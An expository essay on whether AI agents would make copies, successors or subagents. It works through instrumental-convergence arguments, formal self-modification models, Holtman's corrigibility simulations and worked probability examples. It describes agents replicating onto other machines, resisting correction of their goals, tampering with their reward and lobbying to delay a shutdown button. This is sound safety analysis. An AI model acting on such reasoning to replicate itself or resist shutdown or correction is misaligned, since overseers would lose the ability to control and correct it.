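# Whether General AI Agents Would Create Copies, Successors or Subagents, and What This Implies for Self-Replication

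## Copies, successors and subagents: the question and its terms

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A capable agent might make other agents: exact copies of itself, improved replacements, or helpers that do part of its work. AI safety researchers have been interested in this choice since at least 2008, when Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to improve itself and to keep its goal intact. One practical worry, raised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), is that switching off an agent does not switch off the agents it has made. Those agents may also have made others in the meantime.

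Suppose an agent's operator wants a large computation finished by noon on Friday and hasn't specified who, or how many, should do the work. The agent has one machine and estimates a 30 percent chance of finishing in time on it. It could start anyway. It could rent three more machines, install itself on each and divide the work four ways, which it thinks would raise the chance to 80 percent. It could spend Monday writing a faster version of itself, hand over the job and shut down. Or it could keep running, start a few dozen small helper programs that each process part of the data, and combine their results.

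### Kinds of new agent

A copy is a new agent with the same program as its maker. If the agent runs on a neural network, the copy must also have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the network responds to an input. But a language model needs more than weights to act. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that an agent has to transfer: the weights, the prompt with its instructions, and the harness, which is the software that lets the model run commands and see the results.

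Two agents with the same program can still differ a good deal. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, an online essay, distinguishes identical weights from a shared context (the text a model is currently working on), a shared memory bank and a shared reward during training. The agents on the four machines each read only their own quarter of the problem and have different histories by Wednesday, but they are still copies because their weights are identical. Further training, even if brief, changes an agent's weights, so the resulting version is not a copy.

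A successor, such as the faster version written on Monday, takes over from its maker and usually has different abilities. A subagent, such as one of the small helpers, works for its maker while the maker continues to exist. These terms can overlap with "copy" because they describe a new agent's role, while "copy" describes what it consists of. In the same review, Everitt and colleagues give copies of an agent's source code on additional machines as an example of subagents. The three new copies in the deadline case are subagents as long as they report to the original. If the original shuts down and leaves one of them in charge, that copy is a successor.

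Programmers already use "subagent" in roughly this way. *Changes to Subagents* (Willison, 2026) describes coding tools in which a main agent starts a helper with a fresh context and pauses while the helper works. Delegating work this way saves space in the main agent's limited context.

It is harder to say where a tool ends and a subagent begins. *The subagent problem is really hard*, an essay on controlling AI, considers awkward cases such as a corporation, an employee, and a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A later essay, *Tackling the subagent problem*, tries to put such cases on a scale. An agent wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the rest. The agent is about to go to sleep, but it can program a simple robot to go in its place. A few seconds after the agent falls asleep, someone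 will announce the right door. A robot that opens a door at random gets the paperclip 1 percent of the time, while one that acts on the announcement gets it every time. The difference reflects how much information the robot processes after its maker has stopped making decisions. Adding guards whom the robot must trick or bargain with would extend the scale further, up to a robot that the agent itself moves into and controls.

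The essay predicts that this definition will fail without something more, and it probably does fail as a basis for a rule against subagents, but it works well enough as a rough guide. A helper that multiplies the numbers on its list is close to the random robot. A helper that finds itself another machine when its own breaks down is fairly close to being an agent. Counting agents is no easier than defining them. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, observes that even today a "single" AI agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models.

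"Subagent" can also mean a part of one mind with its own goals and beliefs, as Sotala uses it in a wiki entry. For example, someone might procrastinate because one part of them wants to work and another does not. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) similarly describes "sub-agents" that can arise inside a system and work against it. Conflict within a single mind is a separate subject from creating new agents.

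### Changing oneself and multiplying oneself

Self-modification is when an agent changes its own program. Theorists often treat this as the same decision as building a new agent, even though the two seem as different as having an operation and having a child.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal version. An agent follows a policy, a rule that determines its next action from everything it has done and observed so far. In the usual model, an action affects only the environment. In the paper's model, the agent also chooses, as part of each action, the policy that will select the next one. The agent leaves itself unchanged if it chooses its current policy again. Choosing a different policy in effect appoints a successor, which acts from the next step onwards. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its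 next goal instead, and the policy follows from that goal.

Self-modification in this sense includes accidental changes as well as deliberate reprogramming. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because its future policy is different. Ordinary learning does not count, because the policy already specifies what to do after every possible history, including how behaviour should change with experience.

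Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar view with a different argument. They study embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about and are made of the same stuff as the rest of it. To such an agent, its future self is another part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant therefore see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same.

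Treating self-modification as equivalent to building a successor is useful, but the two differ. An agent that edits itself starts with a program that already has its goal, while one that builds another agent from scratch must first get the goal into it. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the builder faces this problem more directly. The builder may also still exist to inspect what it built, which an agent that has overwritten itself cannot do.

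Self-replication means making working copies that can themselves make copies, without human help, though not everyone requires the further copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent's deployment of a complete, functional replica of itself, including its weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Air and colleagues also require the copies to repeat the process. The number of agents grows much faster if the copies also replicate. If an agent makes one copy a day and the copies make none, there are 11 agents after ten days, including the original. If every copy also makes one a day, there are 1,024. The agent with the Friday deadline has not replicated itself in either sense if its operator rents the machines and approves each installation.

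### Goals as numbers

To predict which option an agent would choose, theorists need a precise statement of its goal. They usually use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

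In the deadline case, only two outcomes might matter, a finished computation with utility 1 and an unfinished one with utility 0. The expected utility of working alone is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. With three copies it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the agent copies itself even if it doesn't value copies or its own survival.

It would be a mistake to conclude that clever agents copy themselves as a matter of course. Suppose the utility function also subtracts 0.6 whenever the agent uses machines that the operator did not supply. Copying now has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is less than 0.3, and the same agent, with the same beliefs and the same skill, works alone. (Whether anyone can write such a penalty so that it has no loopholes is a much harder problem.)

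Most agents act many times. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent collect some utility at every step and add it up as u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where u₁ is the utility at the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility at the tenth step is worth about 0.39 of a unit at the first. A small γ would make an agent reluctant to use early steps to build a successor that produces utility only later.

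Reward is a special case of utility. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do, the agent receives a number with each observation, and that number is its utility at that step. An agent with a utility function over the computation tries to get the computation done, whereas an agent that maximises reward tries to increase the number it receives, which normally depends on the computation.

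### Reason, ability and opportunity

Discussions of AI replication often fail to separate three questions: whether an agent has a reason to make another agent, given its goal and beliefs; whether it is able to; and whether its surroundings allow it. In the example, the agent has a reason to copy itself because copying raises the chance of success from 30 to 80 percent. But it may not know how to install a working copy of itself on a new machine, or it may know how but have no money, passwords or connection to the outside.

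Empirical researchers make similar distinctions. Air and colleagues separate propensity, whether a system seeks to replicate, from capability, whether it succeeds if it tries. They measured only capability, and in their tests some models copied themselves onto deliberately vulnerable servers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) groups propensities and capabilities as intrinsic factors and distinguishes them from extrinsic ones, such as a system's permissions and deployment context.

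A propensity is a tendency that an experimenter can observe, whereas a reason follows from a goal and a set of beliefs. A language model might try to copy itself because its training text contains many stories in which AIs do that, even if it has no goal that the copy would serve. An agent may also have an excellent reason to make a copy and never think of doing so.

The formal literature is mostly about whether an agent would have reason to copy, replace or modify itself, rather than whether it could. In their self-modification model, for example, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what real agents can do. If an agent that could change itself in any way would still decline to, then a weaker agent of the same design, with fewer changes open to it, would decline as well. But a proof that some ideal agent would replace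 itself gives no evidence that a real system could, or that anyone has left it the means to do so.

### Three assumptions to check

Formal results about creating agents can seem to contradict each other because they start from different assumptions. Three of these assumptions account for most of the apparent contradictions.

An agent's goal can refer to the world or to the agent itself. A world-directed goal is satisfied by a state of the world, so if the goal is to get a computation done, it does not matter which machine does it. A self-directed goal refers to the agent. Suppose the operator sends a reward to whichever agent hands in the result. If a copy hands it in, the copy gets the reward, and an original that cares only about its own reward gains nothing. It is also not obvious what "itself" means for a program. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists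 five things that a language model's "I" could refer to: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. An agent that shuts down in favour of a copy ceases to exist if "I" is the running process, but loses nothing if "I" is the weights, as long as the file exists somewhere.

The choice also depends on what the maker knows about the new agent. An agent knows a fair amount about a copy, because it knows roughly what it would do itself in the same position, but it knows less about a successor with abilities it lacks. Suppose the faster version would have a 95 percent chance of finishing by Friday if the rewrite went well, and would be useless otherwise. If the agent thinks there is a one in four chance that it has botched the rewrite, the successor's overall chance is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71 percent, so the copies are the better choice at 80 percent. If it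 puts that risk at one in twenty, the same successor has about a 90 percent chance and is the better choice.

The last is what resources the maker has. Four copies on one processor each get a quarter of its time, so the computation finishes at the same time or slightly later. The gain in the example came from the three rented machines. Demski and Garrabrant write that successors or tools must be more capable for the effort to be worthwhile. This seems right for replacements but not for copies, since four equally capable agents on four machines get more done than one. *The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) proposed an early formal model that allows several copiable agents, but many analyses still consider a single agent and its replacement. They also tend to assume that making the replacement takes no time or resources. In the self-modification model, an agent can choose a new policy and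 act on the world in the same step, so the model leaves out the Monday spent writing a faster version.

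## When another agent is worth making

The argument that capable agents would have reason to multiply began with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008, reprinted in 2024). In it, Omohundro predicts that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself, unless its designers took special care. The robot would not need to be programmed to do this. It would only need a goal and the ability to foresee the consequences of actions, since it can't play chess if it stops running. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, which *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), the article's online announcement, defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

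The article covers six drives, from self-improvement to acquiring resources. Replication is not one of them, but the article discusses copies as a means of self-protection. A system with several clones survives the loss of one, and clones in distant places protect it against a local disaster. Omohundro also describes a helper that is not a copy. A chess robot that has to do a lot of sorting might build a second system whose utility function is about finding better sorting algorithms and has nothing to do with chess.

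The simpler idea, that more agents get more done, is clearest in Omohundro's later work. A slide in *Minds Making Minds* (2011) reads, "More copies means more chess, so it will want to replicate." *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives a conditional version, in which an agent that aims to play good chess should try to copy itself if that would let it play more good chess. This is hard to dispute, but the difficult question is whether the condition holds. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is more careful. It says that copies "might together be able to create more utility than a single system", depending on exactly how the goal is formulated.

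The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with very different goals file tax returns, for example, without any inner urge to do so.

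Bostrom discusses five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Making copies is not on this list either. He treats duplication as a reason to care less about survival, because an agent that can easily duplicate itself loses little when one instance stops, provided another keeps its goal. He also mentions it when discussing space colonisation, where an agent could reach a large part of the universe by launching one successful self-reproducing probe. Later summaries give much the same lists. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2018 review, discuss subagents among the safety problems rather than the convergent goals, and Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, treats copying to other machines as one possible form of self-preservation.

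So copying is a means to the convergent aims, and an agent may have better means. A robot at risk from power cuts could store a backup of its program without running it, or buy a generator. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, summarises the convergence claim about power as the view that many kinds of agent would find power useful for their goals and would therefore pursue it. But showing that an agent would pursue power, or make copies, also requires comparing these options with the alternatives. Bostrom similarly concedes that one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent aims, but not which actions it will take to achieve them.

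### From resources to agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their model universe consists of n separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. Its resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent halts, it scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores:

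U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is a perfect planner that always picks a strategy with the highest possible total.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that the region's score is the same whatever happens there. Suppose also that it can extract resources from that region without losing the ones it puts in, and that the extra resources would let it reach a higher total score elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region. A strategy that leaves the region alone gets the same score there, but a lower total elsewhere than the best strategy that extracts. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose in the region.

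They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each region has m cells containing a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it for good and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a cell. It wants as many 1s as possible but doesn't care about one of the regions. If the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the neglected region, or all but one.

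This is a good argument that indifference to a region does not protect it, but the model contains no copies. A second agent would have nothing to do, because the agent already acts in every region at every step. To extend the argument from resources to agents, one could stipulate that the agent can affect certain regions only once it has a copy there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest much the same device for space travel, where the agent's actions have no effect in distant regions until it has obtained and used the resources needed to get there. A copy would then count as a resource, and the theorem would apply. If a copy returned the resources used to make it and made a better strategy possible, every optimal strategy would include making one.

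But the theorem assumes that extra resources never do harm. An agent can leave a spare battery unused, whereas a spare agent consumes energy, makes decisions and may turn out to have the wrong goal. It counts as a resource in the model's sense only if it does what its maker would have told it to do, and whether it would do so is much of what is in dispute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge a related limit. Their agent stands outside its world, and they can handle other agents only by assuming that their agent can predict the outcome of its actions in the regions where those others are.

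In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most goals, rather than for one fixed goal. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome requires staying on. Staying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of these goals, even though survival is not part of any of them. The theorems extend this counting to larger environments in which one action leaves more options open than another.

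But we can't estimate which goals a trained system will have by counting possible goals. The theorems also cover only agents that act optimally in a known environment, and they include no result about copying. If the maker can delete a copy whenever it likes, then making one more or less always adds options. Otherwise the copy also removes some, such as any outcome that depends on nobody else touching the same files. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Making a copy that can't be recalled is a good example of an option that is hard to rank.

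### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent has one task and a world-directed goal, so it only matters that someone completes the task. Working alone, it succeeds with probability 0.6. It could make a second agent that would try independently with the same chance of success. Both would fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one would succeed with probability 0.84. But if the new agent has the wrong goal, it competes with the first for the same machines, and the chance that the task gets done falls to 0.1.

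Let q be the probability that the new agent's goal matches its maker's. Before costs, making it pays if

0.84q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.6

This simplifies to 0.74q > 0.5, so an agent should work alone unless it is more than about 68% sure of the match.

More generally, if a is the chance of success alone, h the chance with a matching agent and b the chance with a mismatched one, q must exceed (a − b)/(h − b). If making the agent reduces utility by c, measured in the same units, whether or not the agent matches, the numerator becomes a − b + c. The table shows how much the threshold changes.

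| Case | Alone | With matching agent | With mismatched agent | Cost | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.68 |
| A mismatch does little harm | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| A mismatch ruins everything | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Making the agent has a cost | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| The maker is weak | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.38 |
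| The maker is very capable | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 |

The agent in the last row would almost certainly succeed alone, so it has little to gain from help and a lot to lose from a mismatch. It therefore needs to be far more confident before creating another agent. Perhaps surprisingly, greater ability makes an agent choosier about creating others for this kind of task. This would be different for an open-ended goal, such as winning as many chess games as possible, where even an excellent player would always benefit from another player.

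Whether q could be near 0.95 depends on how the maker transfers its goal. Proofs about goal preservation suggest that a maker would at least want q to be high. An exact copy looks like the safe choice because it has the same program.

### Copies that fail together

The figure of 0.84 assumes that the two agents fail independently, but an exact copy has the same weights as the original and would probably misunderstand the same problems. In the extreme case, the copy fails whenever the original does, and the pair succeeds with probability 0.6, the same as the original alone. The copy then adds nothing, even if its goals are certain to match the original's, and it isn't worth making if it has any downside.

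For cases in between, suppose the copy's result is the same as the original's with probability r and is otherwise independent of it. The pair then succeeds with probability 0.84 − 0.24r. At r = 0.5 this is 0.72, and q has to exceed 0.81 instead of 0.68.

This creates a trade-off between trust and variety. Say an exact copy has q = 0.99 but r = 0.8. Making it raises the overall chance of success from 0.6 to only about 0.64. An agent with a different design might have q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, which would raise the chance to about 0.74. The less trustworthy agent is the better choice here until its q falls to about 0.76. An agent that takes its own possible mistakes into account may therefore prefer to make an agent with a different design.

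Copies can be useful even if they share blind spots. Many failures have nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. If the danger is a fire or a power cut, an identical copy in another city helps almost as much as a different agent would. Omohundro had this case in mind when he recommended that copies spread out. Copies can also divide the work, as in the Friday deadline example, where they didn't need to catch each other's errors. Shared blind spots weaken the case for using copies to check work much more than the case for using them to get more of it done.

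### Goals that refer to the agent

The calculation changes again if the agent has a self-directed goal. Suppose the operator gives a reward worth 1 to whichever agent hands in the result first. The original gets the reward if it succeeds and the copy fails, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If both succeed, which has probability 0.36, the original comes first half the time. Its expected reward is 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42, compared with 0.6 if it had stayed alone, even though the copy makes the task more likely to get done.

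This is why the wording of a goal matters. The chess robot in *Minds Making Minds* has a utility function equal to the sum of the ratings of the opponents "it" beats. If "it" means only that one robot, a copy's victories add nothing to its utility, and the conclusion that the robot will replicate does not follow. If "it" includes every robot running the program, the conclusion is much more plausible. The slides assume that utility is a function of the environment, which fits the second reading better, but an engineer could easily write the first by accident.

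A self-interested agent could still have a use for other agents. It could make a helper that passes its result back to the original, which would raise the chance of a reward to 0.84. An exact copy would be a poor candidate because "my reward" in the copy's program refers to the copy's own input channel, so the two would be rivals from the start. A self-interested agent therefore has reason to create subagents with a goal different from its own, which is close to the opposite of what the chess argument suggests.

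An agent might also interfere with its own reward. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a robot whose goal is to maximize a number in its memory that counts the chess games it has won. The robot can simply increase the number and never play again, so it has no use for copies that play. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an agent that seizes control of its reward would still have an incentive to preserve itself and gather power and resources, so that the reward keeps coming. Such an agent would still have a reason to make other agents to guard and repair it, even though it no longer needs copies to share its original work.

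### Small goals, short deadlines and crowds

If an agent would succeed alone with probability a, one independent copy raises the chance of success by a(1 − a). This gain is largest when the agent has an even chance alone, and at a = 0.999 it is only about 0.001. Bostrom argues that even a tiny gain is still a gain. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and has made them, can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it could keep acquiring resources to check again. This argument holds only if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. If success is valued at 1 and each copy uses resources the agent values at 0.002, the agent with a = 0.999 would make no copies. A goal that gives even modest weight to saving resources therefore limits copying considerably. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

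Another proposal is to build agents that satisfice, which means they accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. This removes the pressure to make copies in some cases, but never forbids it. If the threshold is 0.5, the agent in the worked example can either work alone or make a copy, and the rule doesn't favor either plan. If the threshold is 0.8, only making a copy passes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that building a powerful subagent that pursues the goal without restraint is a "surefire way to satisfice".

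Deadlines matter because making an agent takes time. Suppose the delay reduces each agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance that at least one of two independent agents succeeds is still 0.75, which is better than the 0.6 from starting immediately alone. If the delay reduced each agent's chance below about 0.37, the agent would do better to start work alone. An agent that expects many urgent tasks could prepare its helpers in advance, so a short deadline is a weaker obstacle for an agent that keeps running than for one with a single job.

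Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts the future heavily would not stop expanding just because the returns recede into the future. The resources for a probe launched a hundred million years from now are spent about as far in the future as the benefits arrive, so discounting shrinks both by about the same factor. Impatience matters through the delay between spending resources on a new agent and benefiting from it.

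Scarcity limits the number of copies more directly. In the example, the first independent copy adds 0.24 to the chance of success, the second adds 0.096 and the third about 0.038. If each uses resources worth 0.05, the agent should make only two. This follows Omohundro's more general resource balance principle, under which a system shifts resources between its parts until a little more would be equally useful in any of them. An agent should therefore stop copying itself when the money would do more good spent on memory or electricity. Bostrom likewise accepts that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find expansion not worthwhile, and that an agent which arrives late may find that its competitors have already taken everything.

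The best answer to the argument from scarcity is self-replication. If each new agent finds its own machine and makes the next agent, the original uses its own resources only on the first copy, and the amount it uses per copy falls towards zero as the line grows. That is how Bostrom's probes can spread so far. It also removes the natural stopping point, because the agent that decided to begin no longer supplies the resources for each further copy. But the chance that a copy's goal will differ from its maker's doesn't fall in the same way. If every copying step preserves the goal with probability 0.99, and errors are never corrected, a line of a hundred copies ends with the original goal only about 37 percent of the time. A maker that cares about the outcome would have to trust the whole line of descendants and not just the first.

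Coordination also takes time. Suppose every agent in a group spends a tenth of its working time coordinating with each of the others. Two agents then do 1.8 times the work of one, and five do 3 times as much. A sixth adds nothing, and a group of ten does no more than a single agent. Better organisation would help a lot. If all the workers report to one coordinator, the time each spends coordinating no longer grows with the size of the group, though the coordinator may become a bottleneck. Copies with the same world-directed goal also have less to bargain over than human colleagues do, although whether they would cooperate depends on their decision theory.

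A shared goal does not determine how many agents there should be. According to LessWrong Wiki, if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave everything to the stronger. Omohundro expects copies to go on protecting themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Both predictions can be right. The weaker agent has reason to shut down if it is certain that the other has the same goal and would make better use of its machine, but if it has a little doubt about the other's goal, it may do better to keep running.

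## Which goal the new agent would be given

A maker that can write a new agent's program can usually choose its goal too, and the standard prediction is that the maker would pass on its own goal. Suppose a chess-playing agent can hand over to one of two successors, one that would play chess slightly better than it does and one that would be very good at collecting stamps. The agent currently values winning chess games, so it compares the successors by how many games each would win. The stamp collector would win almost none, and its success at collecting stamps wouldn't count in its favor.

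This is the reasoning behind Omohundro's claim that agents have a drive to keep their goals intact. It assumes that the agent foresees how the successor would behave and judges that behaviour by its own present goal, not the successor's. Everitt and colleagues showed in their 2016 paper on self-modification that Omohundro's prediction can fail if either assumption is false.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

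In the variant of their model where an agent chooses its next goal, the agent currently has a utility function u and a policy π. As part of an action a, it installs a utility function u′, which leads to a policy π′. The agent then makes an observation, and h′ is everything that has happened up to that point.

An agent needs a value function, a rule that assigns a value Q(a) to each action. Everitt and colleagues compare three. In simplified notation, they are:

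Hedonistic: Q(a) = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Ignorant: Q(a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Realistic: Q(a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

E is the expected value over possible observations, and γ is the discount factor. V(h′, π) is the value of everything that happens after h′ if policy π chooses the actions. The ignorant and realistic agents also use u to score all later steps, while the hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it would have by then.

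The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by sending moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility is the reward. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 to every situation.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the three agents differ. Suppose good play earns an average reward of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.9. Playing well forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After the change, the agent would have no reason to choose one move over another, so suppose its play would earn only 0.1 per step, which is worth 1 in total. Suppose also that it can send the command together with one last good move.

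| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of making the change | Value of leaving its goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | The present one | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always among its best options, because a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. The result is the same if the agent correctly predicts its future policy, so its mistake is judging the future by the new utility function. Its behaviour afterwards is less clear. It may be indifferent to being switched off, or it may act only to survive and keep receiving maximum utility, which would make it hard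 to stop.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself because it expects to keep acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes. It therefore assigns the same value to a ruinous change as to no change. It has no incentive to acquire a new goal, but it could easily do so by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself tend to build agents of this kind.

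Only the realistic agent refuses. It sees that its future self would play badly, and it counts the lost games as a loss.

### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The paper's main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal for its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by that function. Suppose the agent considers installing a policy that would choose a worse action than the original policy after at least one possible observation. The agent would do worse after that observation and no better after any other. Since the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, installing the new policy has a lower value than keeping the old one, so an agent that acts optimally won't install it. The policy at the next step is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies at each later step.

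Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges them by the current utility function. They call agents with such value functions realistic, and admit that the good performance of these agents is "nearly tautological", since the value function is defined to measure it. Their theorem still goes further than Hibbard's earlier result that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent chooses between equally good ones. Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, whose value functions don't anticipate the effects of self-modification.

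"Harmless" here means harmless according to the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Research on corrigibility tries to solve this problem. The theorem also allows the agent to rewrite itself in ways that don't make its behaviour worse, for example to run faster. It covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

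The theorem applies most directly to a successor, since the new policy replaces the old one. With a subagent, the maker is still there to do the rest of the work, so the helper that best serves the maker's goal may well have a narrower goal, as with the sorting system that Omohundro's chess robot builds. But a helper that cares only about sorting might take over machines that the robot needs for chess. A careful maker would therefore give narrow goals to helpers that are too weak or too confined to do much damage, and would have more reason to give a powerful helper its full goal.

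### Successors that differ on paper

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that can create a successor with a different reward function. The agent runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining effort on lobbying. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, unless lobbying changes the date, people press a button to stop petrol car production. From then on, each petrol car earns −2. A correction term in the reward function compensates the agent for what it loses when people press the button, so it has no reason to lobby.

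The agent is a realistic agent in the sense above. It doesn't learn, and it predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulator. At the third step, Holtman gives it an extra action that produces the usual number of cars but also changes the reward function for all later steps.

One set of runs changes the reward for an electric car before the button press. The agent is indifferent between making this change and carrying on as usual if the new reward is 0.5 or 1.5, but avoids the change if it is 2, 2.5 or 3. A petrol car earns 2, so a successor that gets 1.5 for an electric car still builds petrol cars, as the original would have. At 2, the successor is indifferent between the two kinds, and the simulator uses the worst case for how it breaks the tie. A second set of runs changes the reward for a petrol car after the button press. The agent is indifferent to a new reward of 0.5,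 which still makes electric cars the better choice, but avoids 1, 1.5 and 2.

Holtman calls a successor's reward function materially different if it leads to actions that no longer maximise the original one. The agent avoids only materially different reward functions, so it protects its behaviour rather than the exact numbers in its reward function.

This indifference is safe in the simulation because the agent knows every choice its successor will face. If a later shortage forced the factory to choose between three electric cars and one petrol car, the original reward function would give 3 for the electric cars and 2 for the petrol car. A successor with a reward of 0.5 per electric car would get only 1.5 from the electric cars, so it would build the petrol car. A maker that can't rule out such surprises has a reason to pass on its reward function exactly, even where a change seems to have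 no effect.

### When the world reacts to the goal

A realistic agent can still choose a successor with a different goal if someone offers it enough in return. Holtman adds a creature called the Bribal Cat, which offers the factory agent extra petrol cars for deleting the correction term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Its successor then lobbies to delay the button press, which the original had no reason to do. In some runs the agent starts lobbying before the offer arrives, because it predicts that it will accept, and lobbying early puts its successor in a position to score higher on the original function.

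Holtman also tested an agent that loses 10,000 units of reward if its reward function changes. It refuses a change in exchange for 5,004 cars but accepts one for 5,006. The penalty raises the number of cars required by 5,000, as expected when each car is worth 2 units, but enough cars will still persuade the agent. A very large penalty creates other problems. The agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, and anyone who threatened to alter the function could extort cars from it, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

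The same issue is central to *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). Its agents choose their own program for the next step, and an idealised computer with unlimited speed runs it. Orseau and Ring argue that an agent will never make itself less effective if only it can see its program. They then let the environment read the program too, and introduce the "Simpleton Gambit", in which a trusted scientist offers you eternal happiness through an operation that will leave you as intelligent as a stone. In the formal version, the environment gives the best possible outcome for ever to an agent that replaces itself with a program that always takes the same action.

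The answer depends on what the agent values:

- An agent that maximises reward accepts if it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. Let p be the probability that it is, and r the average reward the agent would otherwise get, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accepting is worth at least p per step. Refusing is worth at most (1 − p) + pr, since the best case is a perfect reward if the offer is false. The agent therefore accepts whenever p > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, it needs to be about 67 percent sure, and if r is 0.9, about 91 percent.
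- An agent with a specific goal to achieve accepts if it comes to believe that the goal is out of reach otherwise.
- An agent that seeks knowledge accepts if only the simpleton would get to observe anything new.
- For an agent that tries to predict its observations, the answer is unclear. It learns to predict well in any case, so it may have little to gain.
- A survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program, refuses. Accepting would defeat its goal immediately.

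Orseau and Ring offer these as arguments, not full proofs, but they provide a good counterexample to the idea that an agent always prefers successors that share its goal. The reward-maximiser chooses the simpleton, which has no goal, because of its own present goal.

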